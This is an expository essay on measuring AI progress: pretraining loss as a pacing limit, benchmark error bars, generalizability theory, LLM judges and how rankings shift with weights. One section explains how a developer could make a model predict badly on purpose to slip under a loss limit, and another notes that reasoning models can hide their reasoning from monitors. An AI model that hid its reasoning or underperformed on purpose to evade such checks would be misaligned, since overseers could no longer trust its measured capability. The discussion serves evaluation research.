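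Loss correctly ranks GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which was trained to reason at length. Between them, a 0.028 drop in loss came with a 10-point gain. If that rate held more generally, matching o3's gain over GPT-4o would require loss to fall by about 0.06, a drop that would have taken almost three years at the pace before 2026. One pair of models is weak evidence for a rate, but it gives an idea of how much someone looking only at the loss curve would have missed.

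To build the index, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the group. As a result, outsiders can't recalculate the scores, and the scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

### Progress at a fixed loss

How much of recent progress does loss miss? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this for reasoning models with downloadable weights. The data cover 19 models from January 2025 to July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted an equation of this form:

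index score = a − b · (loss of the base model) + c · (release date in years)

Here c is the number of points the index rises each year among models with the same loss, estimated at 6.9 (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). Over the same period, the best score among open models rose by 13.3 points a year. At a fixed loss, then, the index rose about half as fast as the best open score (52%, 95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

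The release date in this equation stands for everything that improved over time apart from loss. It probably includes better reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but it may also include training aimed at the benchmarks. Ivanov left out one large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it didn't fit on the available machine. Restricting the analysis to one developer's models could change the result more than other variations did, though the change stayed within the margins of error.

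Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the strongest commercial models. The share was probably much higher for OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, since loss barely changed while capability rose a lot. In 2026 it may well have been lower.

Both Pachocki and his critics can cite this estimate. Loss and release date together explain 90% of the variation in the index across the 19 models, so loss matters. But if two open models have the same loss and were released 18 months apart, we should expect the newer one to score about ten points higher.

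### Code as a task distribution

OpenAI measures loss on computer code, so its losses mainly reflect what is most common in code. Much of any codebase is easy to predict, including closing brackets, indentation and the names of variables that have already appeared. Predicting a few of the tokens requires working out what the program is supposed to do.

Suppose 1% of the tokens require this kind of reasoning. If a new model doubles the probability it gives to the right token in each of those cases, its loss on each falls by one bit, but its average loss falls by only 0.01 bits. Another model could get the same average improvement by reducing its loss by 0.0101 bits on each of the other 99%, perhaps by learning the company's naming habits a little faster. The drop is about 0.007 nats, the unit used in OpenAI's curve. At the 2026 rate, loss falls that much in 16 days, so a large improvement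 in reasoning would be hard to spot on the chart.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected to measuring loss on code because recent models train on more code than earlier ones did. Their loss on code would then fall faster than their loss on other text, and the curve would exaggerate how quickly they were improving in general. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data among the things developers adjust to get gains.

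Ivanov checked whether the kind of text mattered by measuring losses on three mixtures newer than the models' training data: web pages, code and miscellaneous material. The losses correlated strongly, and the choice of mixture made little difference to the 52%. This is reassuring about open models in general, but it doesn't settle Ord's objection, because OpenAI may have changed its training data in ways that the developers of open models didn't, and only OpenAI can rerun its 13 models on something other than code.

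### Is the bend real?

Ord also suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it's possible. He reports that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of held-out text.

A small sample is less of a problem here than in an opinion poll. Every model predicted the same text, so an unusually easy sample lowers all their losses and changes the differences between models less than the losses themselves. But a small sample may cover only a few kinds of code, and newer models may be especially good at those.

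Another possible cause is a change of tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Mowshowitz is concerned that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokeniser it introduced with GPT-4o. This tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, so it usually produces fewer tokens for the same text, and each one is harder to predict. If GPT-4o used 5% fewer tokens on this code (an illustrative figure), its loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 per old token. Its improvement on GPT-4 would then be 0.05 rather than less than 0.01.

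An error of this kind would hide progress before 2026 and make the later fall look more sudden, but it couldn't produce that fall unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again.

Anthropic's curve gives some independent support for an acceleration. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling steadily before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. Loss has probably been falling faster this year at both companies, but the figure of seven times describes only one company's models on one company's code.

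### Tokens of different sizes

Differences between tokenisers are a bigger problem when comparing models from different companies. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens and needs 2.4 bits per token, while another splits it into 200 tokens and needs 3.0. Both use 600 bits in total, so they predict the passage equally well. Yet their perplexities are 5.3 and 8, and a rule against going below 2.5 bits per token would stop the first model and allow the second.

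Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokeniser produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any limit on loss per token than equally good models from OpenAI.

According to oaoage, Kaplan says that readers can compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves, because each company measured loss on its own code. Comparing slopes can also mislead. If later versions of the two models in the example both need 540 bits for the passage, the first has improved by 0.24 bits per token and the second by 0.30, so the second slope is 25% steeper for the same progress. Comparing percentage improvements would fix this if both companies had measured loss on the same text, but they didn't.

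### Predicting badly on purpose

In addition to a chart, Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In a compression contest, everyone tries to lower the loss, and it's hard to fake a low loss on text that a model hasn't seen. Under a limit, a developer with a strong model would want a higher loss, which is easy to produce because any model can be made to predict badly.

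Ivanov illustrates the gap between prediction loss and capability with a model that never uses the letter Z, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) uses the same example. The model assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite as soon as one appears in the text, but it could still be extremely capable.

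In a subtler version, a developer trains a model to give certain harmless tokens a probability of 1/1,024 where it would otherwise have given 1/2. The loss on each of those tokens rises from 1 bit to 10. If they make up 1% of the text, the average loss rises by 0.09 bits, or 0.06 nats. On OpenAI's scale, this would raise a model's loss from 0.70, at the edge of the range that Pachocki warns about, back to 0.76 without making the model any worse at mathematics.

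Kaplan's second objection, as oaoage reports it, is that even an honest company can change the loss through ordinary choices about how to train a model and format the test.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The OpenAI study of written reasoning gives this some support because it found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and monitors depend on that reasoning being candid. But the same study links lower loss to reasoning that monitors can't see, so neither lowering loss nor doing more reinforcement learning is clearly safer.

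If Ivanov's estimate applied to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect would be smaller if companies moved their researchers from prediction to reinforcement learning. Ivanov adds that halving the speed is still better than doing nothing, and might even be the right amount. Larsen and colleagues also think a limit on loss would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing development. They consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it at least involves a definite number.

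The lowest achievable loss is unknown, which is one of four difficulties that Larsen and colleagues list and Pachocki himself acknowledges. Even a perfect reader could not predict every part of a text. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code would remove more than a third of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.60, but only 13% if the minimum is 0.30. The same drop could therefore be a major advance or a modest one. Pachocki also says he doesn't know which capabilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

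### A figure that developers could share

To make losses comparable, developers would first need to test their models on the same text. The text should be newer than all of the models, as Ivanov's was, and kept secret until the test so that nobody could train on it. Developers would also have to agree on how much of it should be code, mathematics, conversation and other kinds of text. Reporting a separate loss for each kind would let readers apply their own weights and see whether a company's models had improved on every kind or only on code.

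The companies should then report bits per byte, so that differences between tokenisers matter less. They would need to give every model the same amount of preceding text, since a model can predict a line of code better after reading the whole file than after reading one paragraph. They would also need to agree on what counts as a base model. Otherwise, a company that mixed worked solutions into its ordinary training text might report the loss of a quite different kind of model from those its rivals were testing.

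Outside evaluators would have to run the test, because companies usually keep their base models secret and have reasons to choose a flattering set-up. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with about as much access as the company's own risk assessors. Evaluators with that access at every company could give each base model the same text and record the probabilities it assigns themselves.

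Comparing models token by token could also help reveal deliberately bad predictions. If a model matched its rivals on 99% of the text but, on one narrow group of words, gave the right token a probability hundreds of times lower than they did, its developer would have to explain why.

Mowshowitz argues that companies shouldn't wait for all this before publishing. At first, the change in loss between models from the same company matters most, and a company can report that on any fixed text. But even a perfectly comparable loss would be almost the same for GPT-4o and o3. Kaplan therefore wants several measures alongside it. oaoage lists these as overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

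## Estimating the population score from a sample of tasks

Even if developers agreed on a text to predict or a list of jobs to test, they could run their models on only part of it. A benchmark of 100 programming problems is supposed to show how well a model programs in general. In 1957 the psychologist Robert Tryon described the items on a test as a sample from a larger domain of possible items, and the score on the sample as an estimate of the score on the whole domain. Psychologists call this domain sampling.

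Sampling suits capability scores because expected performance is already an average over a population of tasks. If each task's chance of selection equals its weight in that average, as in the AIQ test, the unweighted average of the sampled results estimates expected performance. The evaluator also needs to know how far off the estimate is likely to be.

### Error bars and clusters

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this reasoning to language models. Miller asks readers to suppose that a benchmark's questions came at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. If each answer is simply right or wrong, a score of s on n questions has a standard error of

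SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

A model that gets 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many questions.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but they often aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and one error in interpreting a passage may lead a model to answer several questions wrong. When Miller treated each passage as a cluster, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 points to 1.34, which means the 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten versions each, the standard error nearly doubled.

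Evaluators can also gain precision without writing more questions. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, because many of the same questions are usually hard for both. If the models' results vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference. Asking each question several times also helps. In an example where difficulty is spread evenly, asking twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. Repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are on the test.

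### Generalizability theory

A score might also change with a different choice of subjects, prompt wording or judge. In 1963 Lee Cronbach and two colleagues reinterpreted the reliability of a test as how accurately one can generalise from an observation to a universe of observations. They developed this into generalizability theory, which estimates the error from each source separately, and published a book on it in 1972.

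*Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) explains the method, which treats each source of variation, such as the items or the judges, as a facet. A person's "universe score" is their average over every observation the decision-maker would have accepted as equally good. For an AI model, this is its expected performance across all acceptable prompts and judges as well as tasks.

In a generalizability study, researchers test a group of models under varied conditions and estimate how much of the variance comes from each source. In a decision study, they then use those estimates to plan a test, for example by working out whether to add more items or more judges.

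Suppose that every model takes the same n items, spread evenly over d domains such as law and chemistry. The error that affects comparisons between models, called relative error, has a variance of

relative error = (model-by-domain variance) / d + (residual variance) / n

Model-by-domain variance arises because one model is unusually good at law and another at chemistry. Residual variance is the remaining noise in single items. The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance in the observed scores that reflects real differences between models:

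coefficient = (variance between models) / (variance between models + relative error)

If scores run from 0 to 1, and the variance is 0.02 between models, 0.01 for the model-by-domain interaction and 0.15 for residual item noise, then a test with 5 domains and 100 items has a relative error variance of 0.01/5 + 0.15/100 = 0.0035. Its generalizability coefficient is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.0035), or about 0.85.

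| Domains | Items in all | Error from domains | Error from items | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.0020 | 0.0015 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.00015 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.91 |

Writing 900 more items for the same five domains helps slightly less than spreading the original 100 over 20 domains. Even an unlimited number of items in five domains would raise the coefficient only to 0.02/0.022, or 0.91, because extra items don't reduce the error from domains.

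To estimate the variance between models, researchers start with the variance of the models' average scores. In the first row of the table, its expected value is 0.0235. They use each model's inconsistency across domains and items to work out that 0.0035 of this is noise, and attribute the remaining 0.02 to differences between the models.

Shavelson and Webb describe a real case in which two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The variance between survivors was 1.84, and the survivor-by-interviewer variance was nearly as large (1.82) because the interviewers got inconsistent information from the same people. Raters added much less (0.27). The coefficient was 0.56. By the same formula, four interviewers and one rater would have raised it to 0.62 with the same number of ratings.

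Relative error leaves out anything that affects every model equally, such as an unusually hard set of domains. That is fine for ranking models. But if a score has to clear a fixed threshold, hard domains matter a great deal, so the evaluator needs the absolute error, which includes their effect. If the domains' difficulty had a variance of 0.03 (an invented figure), a test with five domains would add 0.03/5 = 0.006 to the error, which is more than the relative error in the first row.

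### Fixed and random facets

The coefficient of 0.85 treats the domain facet as random, meaning that the five domains stand for many others. If the evaluator cares only about those five, the facet is fixed, and a model's strength in one of them is part of what the test is meant to measure. The 0.002 then counts as real differences between models instead of error, and the coefficient becomes 0.022/0.0235, or 0.94. The data are the same in both cases, but a claim about only five domains is narrower and so easier to support.

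*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction for AI benchmarks. Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on the test's own questions, while generalized accuracy is accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The two can differ, and evaluators have to calculate them differently.

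Researchers usually assume that a facet is random. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compares two human essay raters with seven AI ones. It treats both raters and tasks as random on the grounds that they represent larger universes. With only two human raters, it provides weak evidence about human raters in general.

### Judges, prompts and repeated runs

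Many benchmarks now use a language model to judge open-ended answers, which adds a source of variation that Miller's formulas don't cover. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured this variation on AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models' responses are safe, using three judge models to assess 141 responses. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average score, their disagreements about particular items for 16.7%, and their different reactions to the wording of the prompt for 12.4%. Variation among items within a hazard category accounted for 20.8%, and prompt wording by itself for less than 0.5%.

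MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, uses an answer key instead of a judge. Messing found that its questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompts for 2.7%. Paying for more questions would therefore help with MMLU, but on AILuminate the money would do more good if spent on judges. Compared with one judge and one prompt, using three of each on AILuminate would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Messing's full set of five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much and cut the error by only about another 5%.

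Much of the variance on AILuminate comes from some judges being stricter than others. This changes the percentage of responses that count as safe, but it doesn't necessarily change how the models rank if the same judge scores all of them. Disagreement between judges about which models are better affects the ranking more.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured that kind of disagreement. Nine judge models scored the answers of 42 AI systems from 0 to 5, three times each, on items from several benchmarks. Differences between systems made up at most 4.5% of the total variance on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, and 19.2% on Arena-Hard. Averaging over enough items can make scores reliable even when this share is small. In the worked case above, models account for only 11% of the sum of the three variances, yet averaging over 100 items brings the coefficient to 0.85.

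The more serious problem is that averaging over items doesn't remove disagreement between judges, just as extra items didn't remove the error from domains. With a single judge, the coefficient can't rise above

(variance between systems) / (variance between systems + system-by-judge variance)

however many items the test has. The next table gives this ceiling for the full panel of nine judges and for the six current ones. The other three were a deliberately weak judge, an old one and a duplicate of a judge already on the panel. The table also gives the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 with 30 items and three runs.

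| | Ceiling, nine-judge panel | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed, nine-judge panel | Judges needed, six current judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

So a benchmark has no single reliability. Evaluators have to specify which judges would have been acceptable, and Anand notes that they never do so in published work.

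How judges give their verdicts matters at least as much as how many judges there are. Anand had used the same general instructions for all the benchmarks. In a matched comparison, using MT-Bench's own instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 from 18 to 3. When judges instead chose the better of two answers, the ceiling rose to 0.986, though this experiment covered only 11 systems. It also revealed a new bias, as a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. An evaluator can balance this out by running every comparison in both orders.

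A coefficient also depends on which systems are in the study. If the variance between models in the worked case were 0.002 instead of 0.02, as it might be among the leading models alone, the same test would have a coefficient of 0.36. Anand therefore prefers to report the smallest difference between two systems that the test can reliably detect:

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 · √(2 × relative error)

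For the test with 5 domains and 100 items, the smallest detectable difference is 16 percentage points, which is large for a test with a coefficient of 0.85. On MT-Bench, with its usual 80 items and one judge, Anand put the minimum at 0.54 points on the five-point scale. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench that Anand found in published papers were smaller, with a median of 0.17. The minimum is based on the nine-judge panel, so better-chosen judges could probably detect smaller differences, but most of these improvements are far below it.

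Safety scores can depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the model-by-benchmark interaction accounted for about 58.8% of the variance across five models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds, so a model that looks safest on one benchmark may not look safest on another. Three alternative versions of the analysis gave coefficients of 0.58, 0.37 and 0.00, all with confidence intervals from zero to at least 0.75. The study was too small to be conclusive, and Shavelson and Webb cite simulations in which stable estimates required at least eight conditions of each facet.

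Repeated runs can make a judge look more reliable than it is. When Anand first asked the judges to score the same answers again, 99.8% of the replies were stored copies of earlier ones, so the judges appeared perfectly consistent. In a small pilot, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) found that a judge gave identical scores on two runs, for a coefficient of 1.000. A judge that repeated the same wrong scores would also get 1.000. Rewording the judge's instructions is more informative because it tests whether the score depends on an arbitrary choice.

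### Loevinger's objection

All these formulas treat at least some of the conditions as random samples. The psychologist Jane Loevinger objected in 1965, in a passage that Shavelson and Webb quote, that the real procedure for choosing test items is "almost invariably expert selection rather than random sampling". More fundamentally, she argued that to draw a random sample from a population, one must in principle be able to list its members, even if the list could never be finished. Nobody has such a list of possible chemistry questions. Loevinger concluded that every facet is fixed, which would mean that a benchmark score supports no statistical inference about questions that aren't on the benchmark.

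McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, defends the idea of an item domain but agrees that writing items is different from sampling them from one. McDonald suspects that people write their best items first. Later items then vary in quality, belong less clearly to the domain and start to fall into subgroups. Writers can also run out of items, as they would after nine questions on the keys of Beethoven's symphonies, though Haydn's 104 symphonies may be enough to treat as an infinite supply.

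The objection has little force against tests built from random programs, because a programming language defines every possible item and a computer draws from them at random. It is much stronger against tests of human work and knowledge. GDPval could list occupations and the tasks within them, but it relied on professionals to think of suitable examples. Humanity's Last Exam had no such list and used only questions that experts chose to submit.

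Shavelson and Webb reply, drawing on the statistician Bruno de Finetti, that items don't have to be drawn at random as long as they are exchangeable, meaning that we have no reason to expect different results from other possible items. Evaluators can partly test this by asking a second team to write items from the same instructions and comparing the scores. The scores won't always agree, since several models' time horizons changed when METR enlarged its set of tasks.

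### Two spans of a bridge

Cornfield and Tukey (1956), in *Average Values of Mean Squares in Factorials*, explain what statistics can and can't do here by comparing inference to crossing a river by way of an island, in a passage that Jessica (2024) quotes at length in *Two spans of the bridge of inference*. In their example, a geneticist experiments on one race of fruit fly. Statistics supports conclusions about that race, which is the span from the near bank to the island. The second span extends those conclusions to the whole species, or to all fruit flies, based on what is known about flies, and better statistics can't strengthen it.

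A benchmark's error bars and generalizability coefficients apply to the inference from its actual items to the set of items that the same people would have written by the same method. This partly answers Loevinger, since statistics can support that limited inference if the items are exchangeable. Inferring from that set what a model can do in an office or a laboratory depends on knowledge of the work.

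Cornfield and Tukey add that it can be worth sampling from a population closer to the one of interest, even if this weakens the inference from the sample to the population it was drawn from. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, so by Miller's formula a score of 41.3% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, even if we treat the projects as independent. Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 questions, has a margin of no more than 2 points. But the Remote Labor Index uses work that someone paid for, so its score is more useful to a reader who wants to know about freelance work, even though it is less precise.

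One of Anand's results shows that the two spans can differ in strength. On a test of text summaries, going from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96. The correlation with a ranking by human experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 and stopped improving well before the test reached that size, because the judges were agreeing more closely on an order that the experts only partly shared.

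A reader of Jessica's post doubted that the first span is ever purely statistical, because most analyses depend on subject knowledge throughout. That seems right for benchmarks. Before applying the formulas, someone has to decide where one domain ends and the next begins, which prompts are requests for the same thing, and which judges are competent.

### Signs that the estimate has failed

The clearest warning sign is that the items were chosen because they were the easiest to collect. Django's share of SWE-bench Verified is an example. Suppose Django supplied exactly half the bug reports and the other eleven projects shared the rest equally. A project's contribution to the error depends on the square of its share, so the estimate would be only about as precise as one from 3.7 equally represented projects. This calculation also assumes that the projects are a fair sample of software. If they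 all have unusually good automated tests, for example, the error bar won't reflect that.

Choosing items on which systems' scores vary widely can also produce a high coefficient. Anand tried 71 items on five systems and kept the 38 on which their scores varied most. In the main study, differences between systems made up 16.6% of the variance on these items, far more than on MT-Bench. The set is useful for telling systems apart, but Anand says it isn't a capability benchmark, because the items don't represent any task distribution.

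Leaked items are harder to spot from the statistics. Suppose a whole test leaks to half of the models in a study, and they answer almost everything correctly. The differences between models grow and the noise in single items shrinks, so the coefficient goes up. To prevent leaks, NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that tests models on datasets their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Researchers can also check for leaks by comparing scores on old items with scores on new, unpublished items of the same kind.

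Finally, a study may contain fewer independent models than it seems to. Anand's 42 systems were 14 models with three prompts each. When Anand measured differences between models rather than between combinations of model and prompt, MT-Bench's ceiling with the nine-judge panel fell from 0.600 to 0.404. Similarly, if forty models descend from four base models, the estimate of how much models differ is based on closer to four observations than forty. The same problem applies to judges. In a separate panel of five open-weight judges, those from different model families disagreed about twice as much as those from the same family, so a panel from one developer may agree partly because its members share training. Researchers can allow for this dependence by treating each family as a cluster, as Miller does with questions about the same passage.

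## Checking whether a ranking survives other weights

Error bars show how much a score might change with a different sample of tasks, but they are calculated with the weights fixed. An evaluator can find out how much a ranking depends on its weights by recalculating it with different ones. This requires no new testing, only each model's result on each group of tasks.

Suppose two models have these results:

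| | Mathematics | Writing | Planning | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.600 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.617 |

B leads narrowly on equal weights. For any other weights, A's lead over B is

0.30 · w(mathematics) − 0.10 · w(writing) − 0.25 · w(planning)

and A is ahead whenever this is above zero.

### The share of weightings that favour each model

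We can picture every weighting as a point in a triangle. At each corner, one group of tasks has all the weight, and at the centre all three count equally. Along the side where planning has no weight, A leads until writing has 3/4 of the total. Along the side where writing has no weight, A leads until planning has 6/11. A straight line between those two points cuts off a smaller triangle at the mathematics corner, and A leads everywhere inside it. Two of its sides are 3/4 and 6/11 as long as the full triangle's, so its area is 3/4 × 6/11 = 9/22 of the whole, which means A leads on about 41% of all weightings.

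With more groups, it is easier to have a computer draw weightings at random. For ten groups, it can pick nine random points between 0 and 1, which divide that range into ten parts, and use the lengths of the parts as weights. Decision analysts call this stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis. *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding* (2024) uses it for a dean comparing students, with 100,000 random weightings for each of three perspectives. The share of weightings that rank one student above another is called the "pairwise winning index".

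A's 41% is a share of the possible weightings, not the probability that A is the better model. It counts all weightings equally, which is itself a choice, and it depends on how the evaluator grouped the tasks. If the evaluator split planning into two groups with the same results, A's share would fall to 3/4 × 6/11 × 6/11, or 22%.

### Weightings someone would defend

Much of the triangle consists of weightings that nobody would propose, such as 98% for writing. If everyone agrees that each group should have at least 20% of the weight, A's share falls from 41% to 34%. If they agree that mathematics shouldn't count for more than either of the other groups, B leads on every remaining weighting. If they want mathematics to have at least half the weight, A always leads.

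We can check the last two cases without random draws. A's lead is a weighted sum, so within any region with straight sides it is largest and smallest at the corners. When mathematics has at least half the weight, A's lead at the three corners is 0.30, 0.10 and 0.025, so it is positive throughout that region. If B leads both when we weight tasks by hours and when we weight them by wages, it leads on every mixture of the two.

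An evaluator can therefore collect the weightings that people defend and check whether the ranking holds under each one. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*, for example, describes indexes for fields such as law and finance that weight capabilities by how often they appear in the field's real tasks.

### Dominance and worst cases

One model dominates another if it does at least as well on every group and better on at least one. No weighting can then put the other model ahead. But there are often several models that no other model dominates, and neither A nor B dominates the other.

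A model can also fail to rank first under any weights even though no other model dominates it. Suppose model C scores 0.65, 0.55 and 0.45. It beats A on writing and planning and B on mathematics, so neither dominates it. But a mixture of 30% of A's scores and 70% of B's gives 0.69, 0.57 and 0.575, which is better than C on all three tasks. Whatever the weights, at least one of A and B scores as high as that mixture, so C never ranks first.

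Another option is to compare the models' worst results. B's lowest is 0.60 and A's is 0.40, so B wins. This avoids weights but makes the grouping even more important, because with very small groups almost every model has a worst result of zero.

Someone choosing a model may care more about how much they could lose by choosing wrongly. The most they could lose is 0.25 with A, if only planning turns out to matter, and 0.30 with B, if only mathematics does. A is safer by this rule, so two reasonable ways of being cautious lead to different choices.

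### How far published rankings move

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) re-ranked 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, using each of the 70 possible selections of four tasks. Six different models came first in at least one selection, and the order of the top three was different in almost 60 of the 70. Dropping half the tasks is a drastic change of weights, but a benchmark's designers might well have started with only four.

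In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) changed task weights indirectly by adding random labels. If 80% of a task's answer key is random, every model does about equally well on that part, so differences between models shrink to a fifth of their size, which affects the ranking just as dividing the task's weight by five would. They then searched for the amounts of noise that would disturb each benchmark's ranking most. On GLUE, whose tasks mostly rank models similarly, this noise reversed the order of 11% of model pairs. On OpenLLM, whose six tasks rank models much less similarly, it reversed 54%, and still 13% when every task kept at least half its labels.

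Zhang and Hardt conclude that the more diverse a benchmark's tasks are, the less stable its ranking is. Some trade-off is unavoidable, since weights can't change the ranking when models place in the same order on every task. The paper's figures come from a search for the worst case, so they are much higher than we should expect from weights chosen for a good reason.

Some leaderboards average models' ranks instead of their scores, so adding a model can also change the order of the others. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ranked models on accuracy, speed and length of output, then averaged the three ranks. On questions about world history, adding the weak model Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude down the speed ranking but not GPT-3.5. *Beyond Arrow* reports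 similar reversals near the top in 44 of 57 subjects. A weighted average of scores doesn't have this problem, because a new model leaves the others' scores unchanged.

More recent studies show that the top place can change even when most of a ranking stays the same. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a suite of six benchmarks covering well over a thousand models. Removing one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, left about 97% of pairs of models in the same order, but the leader dropped to fourth. With weights drawn at random from all possible weightings, the leader changed in 38% of draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. When the draws stayed close to equal weights, the leader changed in 12%.

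*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) varied the mix of subjects by building sets of 1,000 questions in four ways, one of which copied the mix on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena. Changing the mix reversed the order of some pairs of models and changed which model a user would select, even where the overall ranking stayed mostly the same.

Other rankings change less when the weights change. On *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of office-style tasks for AI agents, Kimi K3 came first under all four alternative weightings, though models in the middle changed places. *FinTrace* (2026) combines nine measures of how well models use financial tools, six of which are scored by a language model. Cutting the combined weight of those six from 67% to 50% barely changed the order of the 13 models.

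The clearest way to report such a check is to list the claims that survive it. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) does this for a leaderboard whose designers set the weights by judgement. The same four models were at the top under every combined score tested, but the order of the first three depended on the weights.

Evaluators who try other weights by dropping items also need to allow for chance, because any smaller test will reshuffle nearly tied models. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) does this by comparing each reduced test with randomly reduced ones.

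### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no weights that anyone set by hand. It estimates one capability number for each model from whatever benchmark results exist, so two models don't need to have taken the same tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. This is item response theory applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

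Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Epoch first rescales the results so that random guessing counts as zero, and takes each model's best result on each benchmark. It then estimates every model's capability together with each benchmark's difficulty, slope and noise. This produces a range of plausible capability values for each model, and the model's index is the average of those values. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

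The fit still gives some benchmarks more influence than others. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, but about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08. For a model near a benchmark's difficulty level, the benchmark's influence grows roughly with the square of its slope. If the two were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much as WeirdML for a model near both difficulty levels.

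If models rank in an unusual order on one benchmark, the fit treats much of that difference as noise and gives the benchmark less influence. But if Epoch added twenty benchmarks that tested the same unusual ability, their rankings would agree with one another and the index would shift towards them. Choosing benchmarks therefore has much the same effect as setting explicit weights elsewhere, just as splitting one benchmark in two doubles its weight.

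Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. The *FAQ* acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low scores even if they are very capable in their own field. At the index's launch, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* mentioned plans to let users who disagreed with Epoch AI's choices pick their own benchmarks.

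*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested an early version by dropping benchmarks at random 100 times. In 95% of cases, estimated progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set. This is reassuring about the overall trend, but the test doesn't cover individual rankings or the effect of adding kinds of tasks that nobody had collected.

### When benchmarks agree

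Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is the best argument against worrying about weights. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, falling only to 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single weighted sum of the benchmarks accounts for about half of the variation in scores.

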